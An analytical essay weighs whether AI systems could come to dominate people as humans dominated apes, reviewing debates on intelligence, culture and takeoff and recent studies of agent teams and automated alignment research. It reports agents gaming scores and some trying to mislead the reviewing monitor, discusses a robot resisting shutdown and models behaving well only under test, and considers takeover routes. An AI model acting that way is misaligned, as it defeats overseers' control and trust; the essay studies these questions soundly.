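François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. He claims that a clever person raised in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape, and that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. In his view, civilisation might build a superhuman AI, using books, computers and mathematics from countless contributors, but no individual could do it alone. He concludes that a superhuman AI could not build a better one alone either.

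Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His main objection is that Chollet's reasoning would also show that humans can't outdo chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the smartest has never built a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. He also argues that Einstein and an average person have the same kind of brain, so we can infer little from the modest rewards of genius about what a very different brain could do.

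Chollet also mentions children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak. Yudkowsky compares this to vision, which develops badly in an animal raised in the dark. Because children normally grew up among people, natural selection did not favor brains that work without human company. Cases of isolated children therefore don't show how much of human intelligence lies outside the brain.

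Yudkowsky's objection refutes the idea that brains don't matter, which few defenders of the cultural niche hypothesis hold. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a better brain can eventually lead to much more power, but humans first had to develop a culture, which took some 250,000 years. How much else the objection shows depends on how long that process would take for AI.

DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, began training its first AlphaGo program on records of expert Go games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and in three days surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, points out that it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. He takes this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge won't hold AI back for long.

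DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program played as many games as about 27 such careers. This was possible because a computer can play a game of Go quickly and always determine the winner correctly. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Go is a closed system. Nobody can test a cassava recipe that way, because the harm may take years to appear. The result is therefore better evidence about subjects with fast, cheap and reliable tests than about those where testing has to wait for events in the outside world.

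AlphaGo Zero also accumulated knowledge, by learning from games its earlier versions had played. This makes it a poor counterexample to the claim that great skill requires accumulation, but it shows that accumulation need not take centuries or involve people. Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky on these questions since 2008, replied that one more powerful tool is little evidence about AI as broad as the world economy, because most complex software combines many tools.

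Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, with advice from four strong young players. In the reply for MIRI, he argues that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information, so a machine might beat a thousand people without having a thousand times the brainpower of one. But the game is weak evidence against collective brains in general, because the crowd chose its moves by voting, which is a poor way to pool skill, and Kasparov had learned from generations of chess books and teachers. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that every child has to learn from scratch, whereas software can be copied along with everything it has learned.

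### One machine or a society

Grace also thinks human power comes from shared discoveries. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of discoveries people made between Alice's time and his, and because banks and messaging systems let far more people coordinate.

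If so, nobody should expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to achieve what only a society can. Building the atomic bomb took the Manhattan Project about a hundred thousand people and several years, and hiring the brilliant John von Neumann did not make that effort unnecessary. Someone twice as smart as anyone else would earn more and buy more of the technology that everyone else uses, but would not get technology that is twice as good.

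Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual rather than the number of people. If no individual can solve a mathematical problem, all of humanity can't solve it either, so a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass the whole species at once.

The obvious reply to the rest of the argument is that AI systems can be copied. If one machine could do a good engineer's work ten times as fast, ten thousand copies could do as much work as a hundred thousand engineers. In practice they would do less, since they would have to coordinate and wait for experiments and factories. But enough copies could match a society without each being a hundred thousand times smarter than a person. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters. She thinks that AI systems with a combined capability slightly greater than von Neumann's probably couldn't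 take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

Grace also makes a larger concession, which is that machines might outcompete people even though she rejects the usual reason for expecting it. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, in which case the mistake about individual intelligence may make little difference to the outcome.

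Her remaining objection is that Bob's power depends on what society allows him to do, such as own property, take a job or vote. AI systems may have none of these rights, and their earnings would normally go to their owners. This gives people some leverage, especially early on. But Cortés had no rights in Mexico when he landed, and he got what he needed from allies and a hostage. People also have reasons to give AI systems access. For example, an assistant needs to be able to open the accounts to do the bookkeeping.

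Grace also notes that the usual argument about AI seems to apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. The comparison is useful if power belongs to groups, but corporations consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. A company staffed by machines might lack these safeguards.

### Steps that happen only once

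In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the difference between chimpanzees and humans can't recur. He describes two steps from nothing to something, one to symbolic language and the other to cumulative technology. An AI could improve on human physics, but the step from no physics to physics can't be repeated. People also understand principles of physics, economics and game theory that would apply to any future machine, while chimpanzees can't understand human science or politics at all.

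*Disjunctive AI scenarios individual or collective takeoff* discusses the stronger claim that a lone human is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee, and gives the reply that only humans can learn language. Vinding's argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he accepts that humans have unusually cultural brains.

The main problem for Vinding's argument is that most of the growth in human power came after people had developed language and cumulative technology. They had both ten thousand years ago, and they and their livestock now weigh about a thousand times as much as they did then. Neanderthals also had technology that built on earlier inventions, and probably some form of speech, but they still disappeared when *Homo sapiens* spread. Differences of degree can therefore decide which group controls the other. Machines that think faster and can be copied might gain such an advantage without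 taking any step comparable to the invention of language.

There could also be further steps that nobody can describe yet. Hominins without language could hardly have predicted what language would make possible. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner design to someone in 1517, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. And understanding something in general terms may not help anyone resist it, since a programmer can know exactly how a chess engine works and still lose to it.

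Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wide. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A beginner might have a rating of 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for perfect play. The gap between Carlsen and perfection is therefore just over a quarter of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov.

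But a gap that looks small on this scale can be decisive in a contest. The standard formula for the weaker player's expected share of the points is

> expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A chess player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2 percent of the available points. Grace distinguishes contests, where a side only has to be better than its opponent, from tasks that leave little room for improvement, such as making forks, which are already about as good as they need to be. Vinding's chess figures are good evidence against placing all humans at one point near the bottom of a scale of intelligence, but they give little reassurance about competing with something above the top of the human range. Vinding says that his essay is not a case for complacency. He mainly doubts that a single AI will suddenly leave everyone else behind.

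The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reason for thinking that the human jump may not recur. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or accumulating culture, so it's not surprising if fairly simple changes made humans much better at these things. AI developers already try to make their systems useful, so they should have missed fewer large, easy improvements.

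This is a good reason to expect smoother progress, but it depends on developers pursuing the right abilities. They might concentrate on how well each system works alone and neglect how well thousands of systems build on one another's work. A small change in that ability could then have a very large effect, as a similar change may have had in hominins.

### Whether machines would value human diversity

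Levy uses the deaths of explorers to argue that machines would need culture as well as intelligence to outdo people. They could start with everything people have written, but would have to keep adding to it as the world changes. Levy sees no reason why they couldn't, and thinks they might become better at it than people. He is still optimistic, because he expects such machines to have a reason to keep people around.

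Levy suggests that machines would want people's different opinions because disagreement helps expose mistakes. People look for evidence that supports their own theories and for flaws in everyone else's, so they judge other people's ideas better than their own. A group with varied opinions therefore examines each idea thoroughly, while a group whose members all think alike can become more and more confident in a mistake. Levy also suggests that using real human diversity may be more efficient than simulating it, in which case machines would want people to live well enough to keep investigating questions that interest the machines.

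This would protect people only if human opinions stayed useful. Levy accepts that they would be worth more if people did not fall too far behind the machines, and he expects people to keep up by adopting the machines' inventions. But chimpanzees have hardly benefited from human inventions, because they can't use most of them. People might be just as unable to use the ideas of a much more capable machine.

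People would also have to contribute more than the machines could produce with the same land and energy. Henrich's model allows a rough estimate of how small people's contribution might be. In it, adding people to a population raises the expected skill of its best member by β times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the population grows. If machines outnumber people by a hundred to one, including the people adds only β × ln 1.01, or about 0.01β, while doubling the number of machines would add about 0.69β. This estimate treats people as more learners of the same kind, so it leaves out the value of thinking differently, which is what Levy cares about. On this estimate, people would have to be valuable for their differences, because their numbers would add almost nothing.

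Even if machines did need human diversity, they might meet that need without leaving many people alive or free. Plant breeders value the genetic diversity of crops' wild relatives, and they preserve much of it as frozen seeds. People value hens for their eggs and keep vast numbers of them in cages. Machines that valued human opinions might keep only records, simulations or a few thousand people. Levy's argument gives them some reason not to destroy human thought altogether, but a much weaker reason to let eight billion people run their own affairs.

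Levy doesn't claim his argument is decisive. He concedes that machines might simulate diversity more usefully than people could supply it, or that machine culture might do people more harm than good. The first half of his argument, that machines would need something like a culture, is plausible. The second half is weaker, because machines could want variety without wanting people to flourish.

### Shared or private innovation

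In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve so quickly that it overpowered everyone else, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson explains human dominance by how innovations spread. Early humans became able to accumulate knowledge through culture, and chimpanzees could not copy this ability because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. The advantage could spread only as humans spread. Other people could imitate farming and industry, however, so latecomers also gained a lot. Hanson expects AI to be more like farming and industry, with many developers copying one another's improvements.

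Hanson's favourite example is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team used computer tools to build better ones, much as people fear a self-improving AI might do. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that a few great insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also require thousands of small improvements by a large community. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking, whereas the mouse didn't improve Engelbart's brain.

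Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they learned, because systems with different designs would store it in incompatible ways. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares their predictions with events about 15 years later, concludes that Hanson was right about this. Most developers had adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement for one purpose often helped with others. People could also merge some related models by averaging the numbers that encode what they had learned. Yudkowsky was more accurate about Cyc, a large hand-built database of facts that Hanson had considered a promising route to AI.

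Developers don't share everything. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training methods from its 2023 report on the model, but rivals had comparable models within about a year. That supports Hanson's view, at least for leads of that length.

But sharing among developers mostly affects whether one AI could dominate the others. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that even if AI systems traded improvements freely, people couldn't install a better algorithm in their own brains. Hanson's explanation of the chimpanzees' fate would then apply to people, because innovations would spread quickly among AI systems and hardly at all to humans. People could own and use AI systems, which chimpanzees never could with humans, but that helps only while the owners stay in control.

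Hanson replied by asking why a hostile AI would fight people instead of trading with them. Economists have shown that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in what it does comparatively well. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a sceptic predicts on these grounds that early humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees. His opponent answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth.

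Gains from trade also don't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors appeared, but their work was no longer worth their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People, unlike horses, can own property and live off it without working, but whether they would keep it depends on who enforces the law.

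### Whether human power lies in technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people have become powerful through technology. Modern humans are biologically much like ancient ones, but they can change the planet's climate, and by ancient standards they are already superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more technology that adds to people's abilities, so they think the important question is how much power people let AI systems have. They recommend limiting what the systems can access, monitoring them, and having ways to shut them down safely.

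They also doubt that machines will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting world events, because luck and missing information limit how well anyone can do. That may be true of some tasks, but, as Yudkowsky asked Chollet in the MIRI reply, why think people are any closer than chimpanzees to the upper limit of skill at science?

Another problem is that earlier technologies needed a person to use them. A rifle, for example, adds to the power of whoever fires it. An AI system that could choose targets, run machinery and order supplies could use other technologies itself, so if power lies in technology, it may go to whatever operates the technology.

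The history of chess gives reason to doubt that people with tools can keep up with AI. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. For a while, a person and a machine together could beat either one alone, but chess engines are now so good that a human partner usually adds little. Grace is more hopeful about large, infrequent decisions, where someone with a calculator does about as well as someone who can do the sums in their head. People with tools seem likely to keep up when they have time to think and can still contribute something, but not in a fast contest against an AI that performs as well without human help.

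Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient.

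This position doesn't require a ceiling on what AI can do. Humans had modern-sized brains long before they dominated other species, which also fits the idea that ability can arrive well before power. But this is an argument about how quickly power follows ability. A delay would give people time to prepare, which helps only if they use it, and the delay would be shorter if machines could make some of the organisational changes themselves.

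### Whether machines would want control

A machine that could take control might not want to. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Primates evolved that drive because high rank helped them reproduce, and machines have no such history. The usual reply is that control is useful for almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. The fate of apes supports this reply, since loggers harm chimpanzees to get timber, without needing any drive to dominate them.

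In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to the argument that competition will favour selfish AI systems, as natural selection often favours selfish animals. They compare AI development to domestication, because developers can choose obedient and harmless systems, much as Belyaev chose calm foxes. They accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

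Comparing AI development to selective breeding is reasonable as long as people do the choosing, but breeders can select only for what they can observe. The foxes Belyaev bred for tameness had no reason to pretend to be calm. A machine that understood the test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, so developers who relied on the test would select for pretence as well as good behaviour.

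### What remains of the analogy

These critics do not dispute that humans dominate other animals, but they challenge the later steps in the analogy, from what caused that dominance to what machines would do with similar power.

| Argument | What it challenges | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Human power comes from civilisation or technology | That humans dominate because each of them is more intelligent | Machines might take over the know-how and operate the technology |
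| A machine should be compared with a society | That surpassing one person would be enough | Many copies with enough access could match a society |
| Language and cumulative technology can begin only once | That a similar gap could open again | Differences of degree can be decisive |
| Innovations spread to rivals | That one machine could leave all others behind | Machines as a group could leave people behind |
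| Machines would value human diversity, lack a drive to dominate, or be bred for obedience | That machines in control would leave people little room | Machines could still harm people as a by-product of other goals |

The criticisms most weaken the premise that humans dominate because they are more intelligent. That premise is false if intelligence means only what one mind can work out alone, but it is closer to the truth if intelligence includes the ability to learn from others and add to what they know, because chimpanzees have much less of that ability. The analogy must then use the same meaning for machines, so a high score on a test of individual reasoning is not enough evidence that they could dominate humans. They would have to acquire human know-how, improve it together and act on it without needing people's permission.

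## Which conditions of human cultural success AI systems meet

If cultural-evolution accounts are right, humans became dominant because they inherited a lot of know-how, lost little of it in copying, and learned from many people who did things differently. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 inherit and copy know-how far better than people do, and developers can run them in very large numbers, but they are less varied than people. The evidence on whether they can cooperate and build on one another's work is recent and comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score.

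### What a model gets from text

A child takes about twenty years to absorb a small part of what its society knows. A language model gets much of the written part in a single training run, in which software repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next piece of text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Someone reading eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much.

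Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that this inheritance is the key to understanding such models. They see a large model more as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated than as an intelligent agent. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take the idea further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). On their account, someone who asks a chatbot about grafting apple trees is dealing indirectly with the gardeners who wrote about it. They compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can use. Grain grades, for example, let a distant buyer know roughly what a shipment contains without inspecting it.

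Farrell and Shalizi point out that developers train models to do well on average, which means accepting worse performance in rare situations. A model will therefore tend to be weak on anything really new and on matters that concern small or poorly documented groups. For example, it is more likely to be right about steelmaking than about the call that attracts honeyguides near one village in Mozambique, and it may give no sign that its answer is unreliable.

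A lot of know-how has never been written down. Henrich told Patel that men in hunter-gatherer societies run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are 36 to 40. They have spent the years in between learning tracks and animal behaviour, mostly by practice. Surgeons and welders also know things they could not fully put into writing, and so does anyone who has worked out which official in an office really makes the decisions.

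Text also does not supply the equipment needed to use the methods it describes. Burke and Wills had fire but did not know to roast their nardoo. A language model's training data probably includes that method, but the model has no fire with which to use it.

### Copies and numbers

Human groups lose some know-how each time they pass it on, but a developer can copy a model exactly and run as many copies as its computers can handle. The developer could restore the whole population from a single surviving copy, whereas a human group with only one canoe builder left cannot copy that person's skill exactly.

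But exact copying removes useful mistakes along with harmful ones. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both the loss, α, and the spread, β, equal to zero, so a population of any size stays as skilled as it was. Henrich raised a similar worry when Patel asked him about AI, since many human innovations began when somebody made a copying mistake that improved the result. With perfect copies, any improvement has to come from what the copies do afterwards.

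Copies of an AI model can do a lot, because their answers vary at random and they work on different tasks. But AI systems can also lose know-how, mostly because nobody records it. What one copy works out normally disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it in a file or uses it to train a later model. Farrell and Shalizi note that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

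Large numbers are the easiest condition for AI systems to meet. An Ache man watches about 300 other men make tools in his lifetime. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes how OpenAI put 10,000 *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on a single problem for 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work.

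### How much the copies differ

Ten thousand copies of an AI system are as useful as ten thousand minds only if they try different things. If an attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred copies making independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but if they all make the same attempt, the chance is still 1 percent.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models' answers differ. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Software scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with a score of 1 for identical answers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so using several models added less variety than one might expect. When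 the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

These scores may exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. Of the pairs they picked out as expressing different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people might also mostly compare time to a river.

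Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 604 mentioned a river. By a standard measure of diversity, the answers had about as much variety as six equally common metaphors would. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. So a thousand copies don't supply a thousand different ideas by default, though users can get more variety from them. It is unclear whether the copies do worse than a thousand people would.

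Sameness among AI systems would probably slow innovation, because a uniform population has fewer ideas to combine and is more likely to settle on the first decent solution. Henrich told Patel that human societies get new information from shocks such as wars and pandemics, and from chance meetings. He mentioned a study that found Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more often if their employees visit the same coffee shops. He worries that a very uniform population of AI systems would lack these sources of new information.

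Patel suggested in reply that AI would make it possible to copy a whole successful organisation, down to how its board makes decisions, and set a thousand copies to work on different problems. Henrich found this interesting but thought that such an exact copy might not work a decade later, when everything around it had changed. He added that keeping many different versions could fix this. That seems right, since software versions are cheap to store, but someone would still have to pay to run versions that look worse today and might be useful later.

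### Conventions and teamwork

People who cooperate in large groups rely on shared conventions, and language models can form these without a leader. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 or more. Each agent chose a name from a list, and both gained points if they chose the same one. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds, but nearly the whole group soon used the same name.

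The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have. On their first turn, the agents chose among the names without any clear bias, yet the groups settled on some names much more often than others. The bias appeared once the agents had different memories of earlier rounds, so a developer who tested only single agents would not have predicted it.

The naming game experiment is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but every agent gained by agreeing, so none had a reason to cheat. The experiment did not test how agents handle the temptation to shirk, which hunters in a communal drive had to overcome.

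Teams of agents do not always outperform a single agent. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, teams with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Earlier that year, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of failed team projects and found agents that withheld information from one another, repeated finished steps or stopped without checking the result. The models in both studies are now old, but human teams also lose time when they pass on half-finished work.

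The project with 10,000 agents is the most impressive success so far. It produced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is unclear how much the agents gained from cooperating, from making so many attempts, and from the work of people studying the same problem. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic, a rival AI company, accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of research.

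A proof also gives a team a single clear goal, which most large organisations don't have. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the American War Production Board, which had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. They argue that no calculation can settle such trade-offs, and that officials at every level keep adjusting their aims and methods to one another. Agents that work well towards one score might be much worse at handling these trade-offs, which experiments on agent teams have hardly tested.

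### Whether agents build on one another's results

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents under conditions much like those in Henrich's model. Each group of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault in a small language model, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. An agent would propose a training method, run it for about half an hour and receive a score. It would then post the result and the code on a shared forum, where a leaderboard ranked all the methods, so the agents could find the best work and extend it.

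Scores improved over time for all ten faults. For seven of them, 28 experienced researchers had also suggested methods, and the agents' best method overtook the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and learn from each score, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test. The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher.

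Chen and colleagues tested what the agents gained from sharing by removing parts of the system in the sycophancy task. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent for the complete system. Without an initial review of published research, they closed 20.7 percent, compared with 29.4 percent. Sharing with one another and inheriting knowledge from people both seemed to help, but each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's two scores differ by about as much as the forum seemed to add.

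The agents explored little. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one approach already prominent in the literature. This did no obvious harm, since scores kept rising while the range of ideas narrowed slightly. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not help. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only novel methods, the results were at least as good on the main score, but on a separate test of behaviour they were better for one fault and worse for another. However, a run lasted at most 48 hours, and the harm from settling early on one approach may take much longer to appear.

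Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the software that reviewed their plans. Human groups use norms and punishment to limit such behaviour. In this study, the researchers wrote the rules and had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 enforce them. This worked well enough, but a monitor that uses the same model as the agents may share their blind spots.

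In human culture, each generation also shapes the next. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by having an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The agent did only part of Anthropic's job, since it dealt with only those ten faults and could change only the training data. But one model had passed on good behaviour to a more capable successor without a person designing the lessons.

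### What one agent can add

Agents can also add to human knowledge without a team. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model had tried about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

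In mathematics, these results contradict the strong claim that one mind adds almost nothing to what its society already knows, because single agents repeatedly did within hours what the world's mathematicians had not done. But each agent started with much of what mathematicians had written, none of which Grace's Stone Age genius would have had. The results therefore fit a weaker claim, that an individual can add a great deal after inheriting enough knowledge.

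Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's view that mathematicians will need months to judge whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques. The answer has limited bearing on the comparison with humans, because human know-how also grew largely by combining existing techniques.

The proofs are harder to fit into Farrell and Shalizi's account, because a library contains the same mathematics but can't prove theorems. They could reply that markets are also social technologies, and can organise production that no single participant could plan. Their account convincingly explains where a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't imply much of a limit on what the model can do with them.

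OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Those two had built on another result and repeated its mistake.

Quick and reliable checking is something all these projects had in common.

| | Agents per problem | Time | How results were checked |
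|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | Proof in Lean |
| October 2026 release | Mostly one | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average | Lean for many proofs |
| Ten faults in small models | Five | Up to 48 hours | Automatic tests |

Humans could also accumulate culture when checking whether a practice worked was slow and unreliable, as with processing cassava. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents can do the same. Henrich gave Patel an even slower example, the spread of small monogamous families under one branch of Christianity, which he thinks transformed European societies over centuries. He doubted that an AI would have thought of it.

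### What people still control

In each of these projects, people chose the problems, paid for the computing and decided what to publish. Henrich told Patel that he is most interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, because people have things they care about and want to invent. The results from the agents that worked on faults in small models support part of his reasoning. The agents did just as well when they chose their own line of research as when they started from an expert's idea, but people had decided which faults to reduce.

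People also control most laboratories, although machines can do some of the work in them. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues described a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. The robot chose each new experiment based on earlier results, but people had built the laboratory and set its goal. To test a new drug or alloy, AI agents would need somebody to give them access to a laboratory, materials, electricity and repairs.

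AI systems have no legal standing of their own. Courts in the United States and Britain ruled in 2022 and 2023 that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. An AI system therefore can't own the computers it runs on or sue someone who switches it off. But a company can own property and sign contracts while software makes most of its decisions, which weakens this safeguard.

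Permission to act is the easiest of these conditions to grant, since it takes only a change in settings and usually saves someone time. Chen and colleagues wrote the rules for their agents, but a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each new method and decided whether to let it run.
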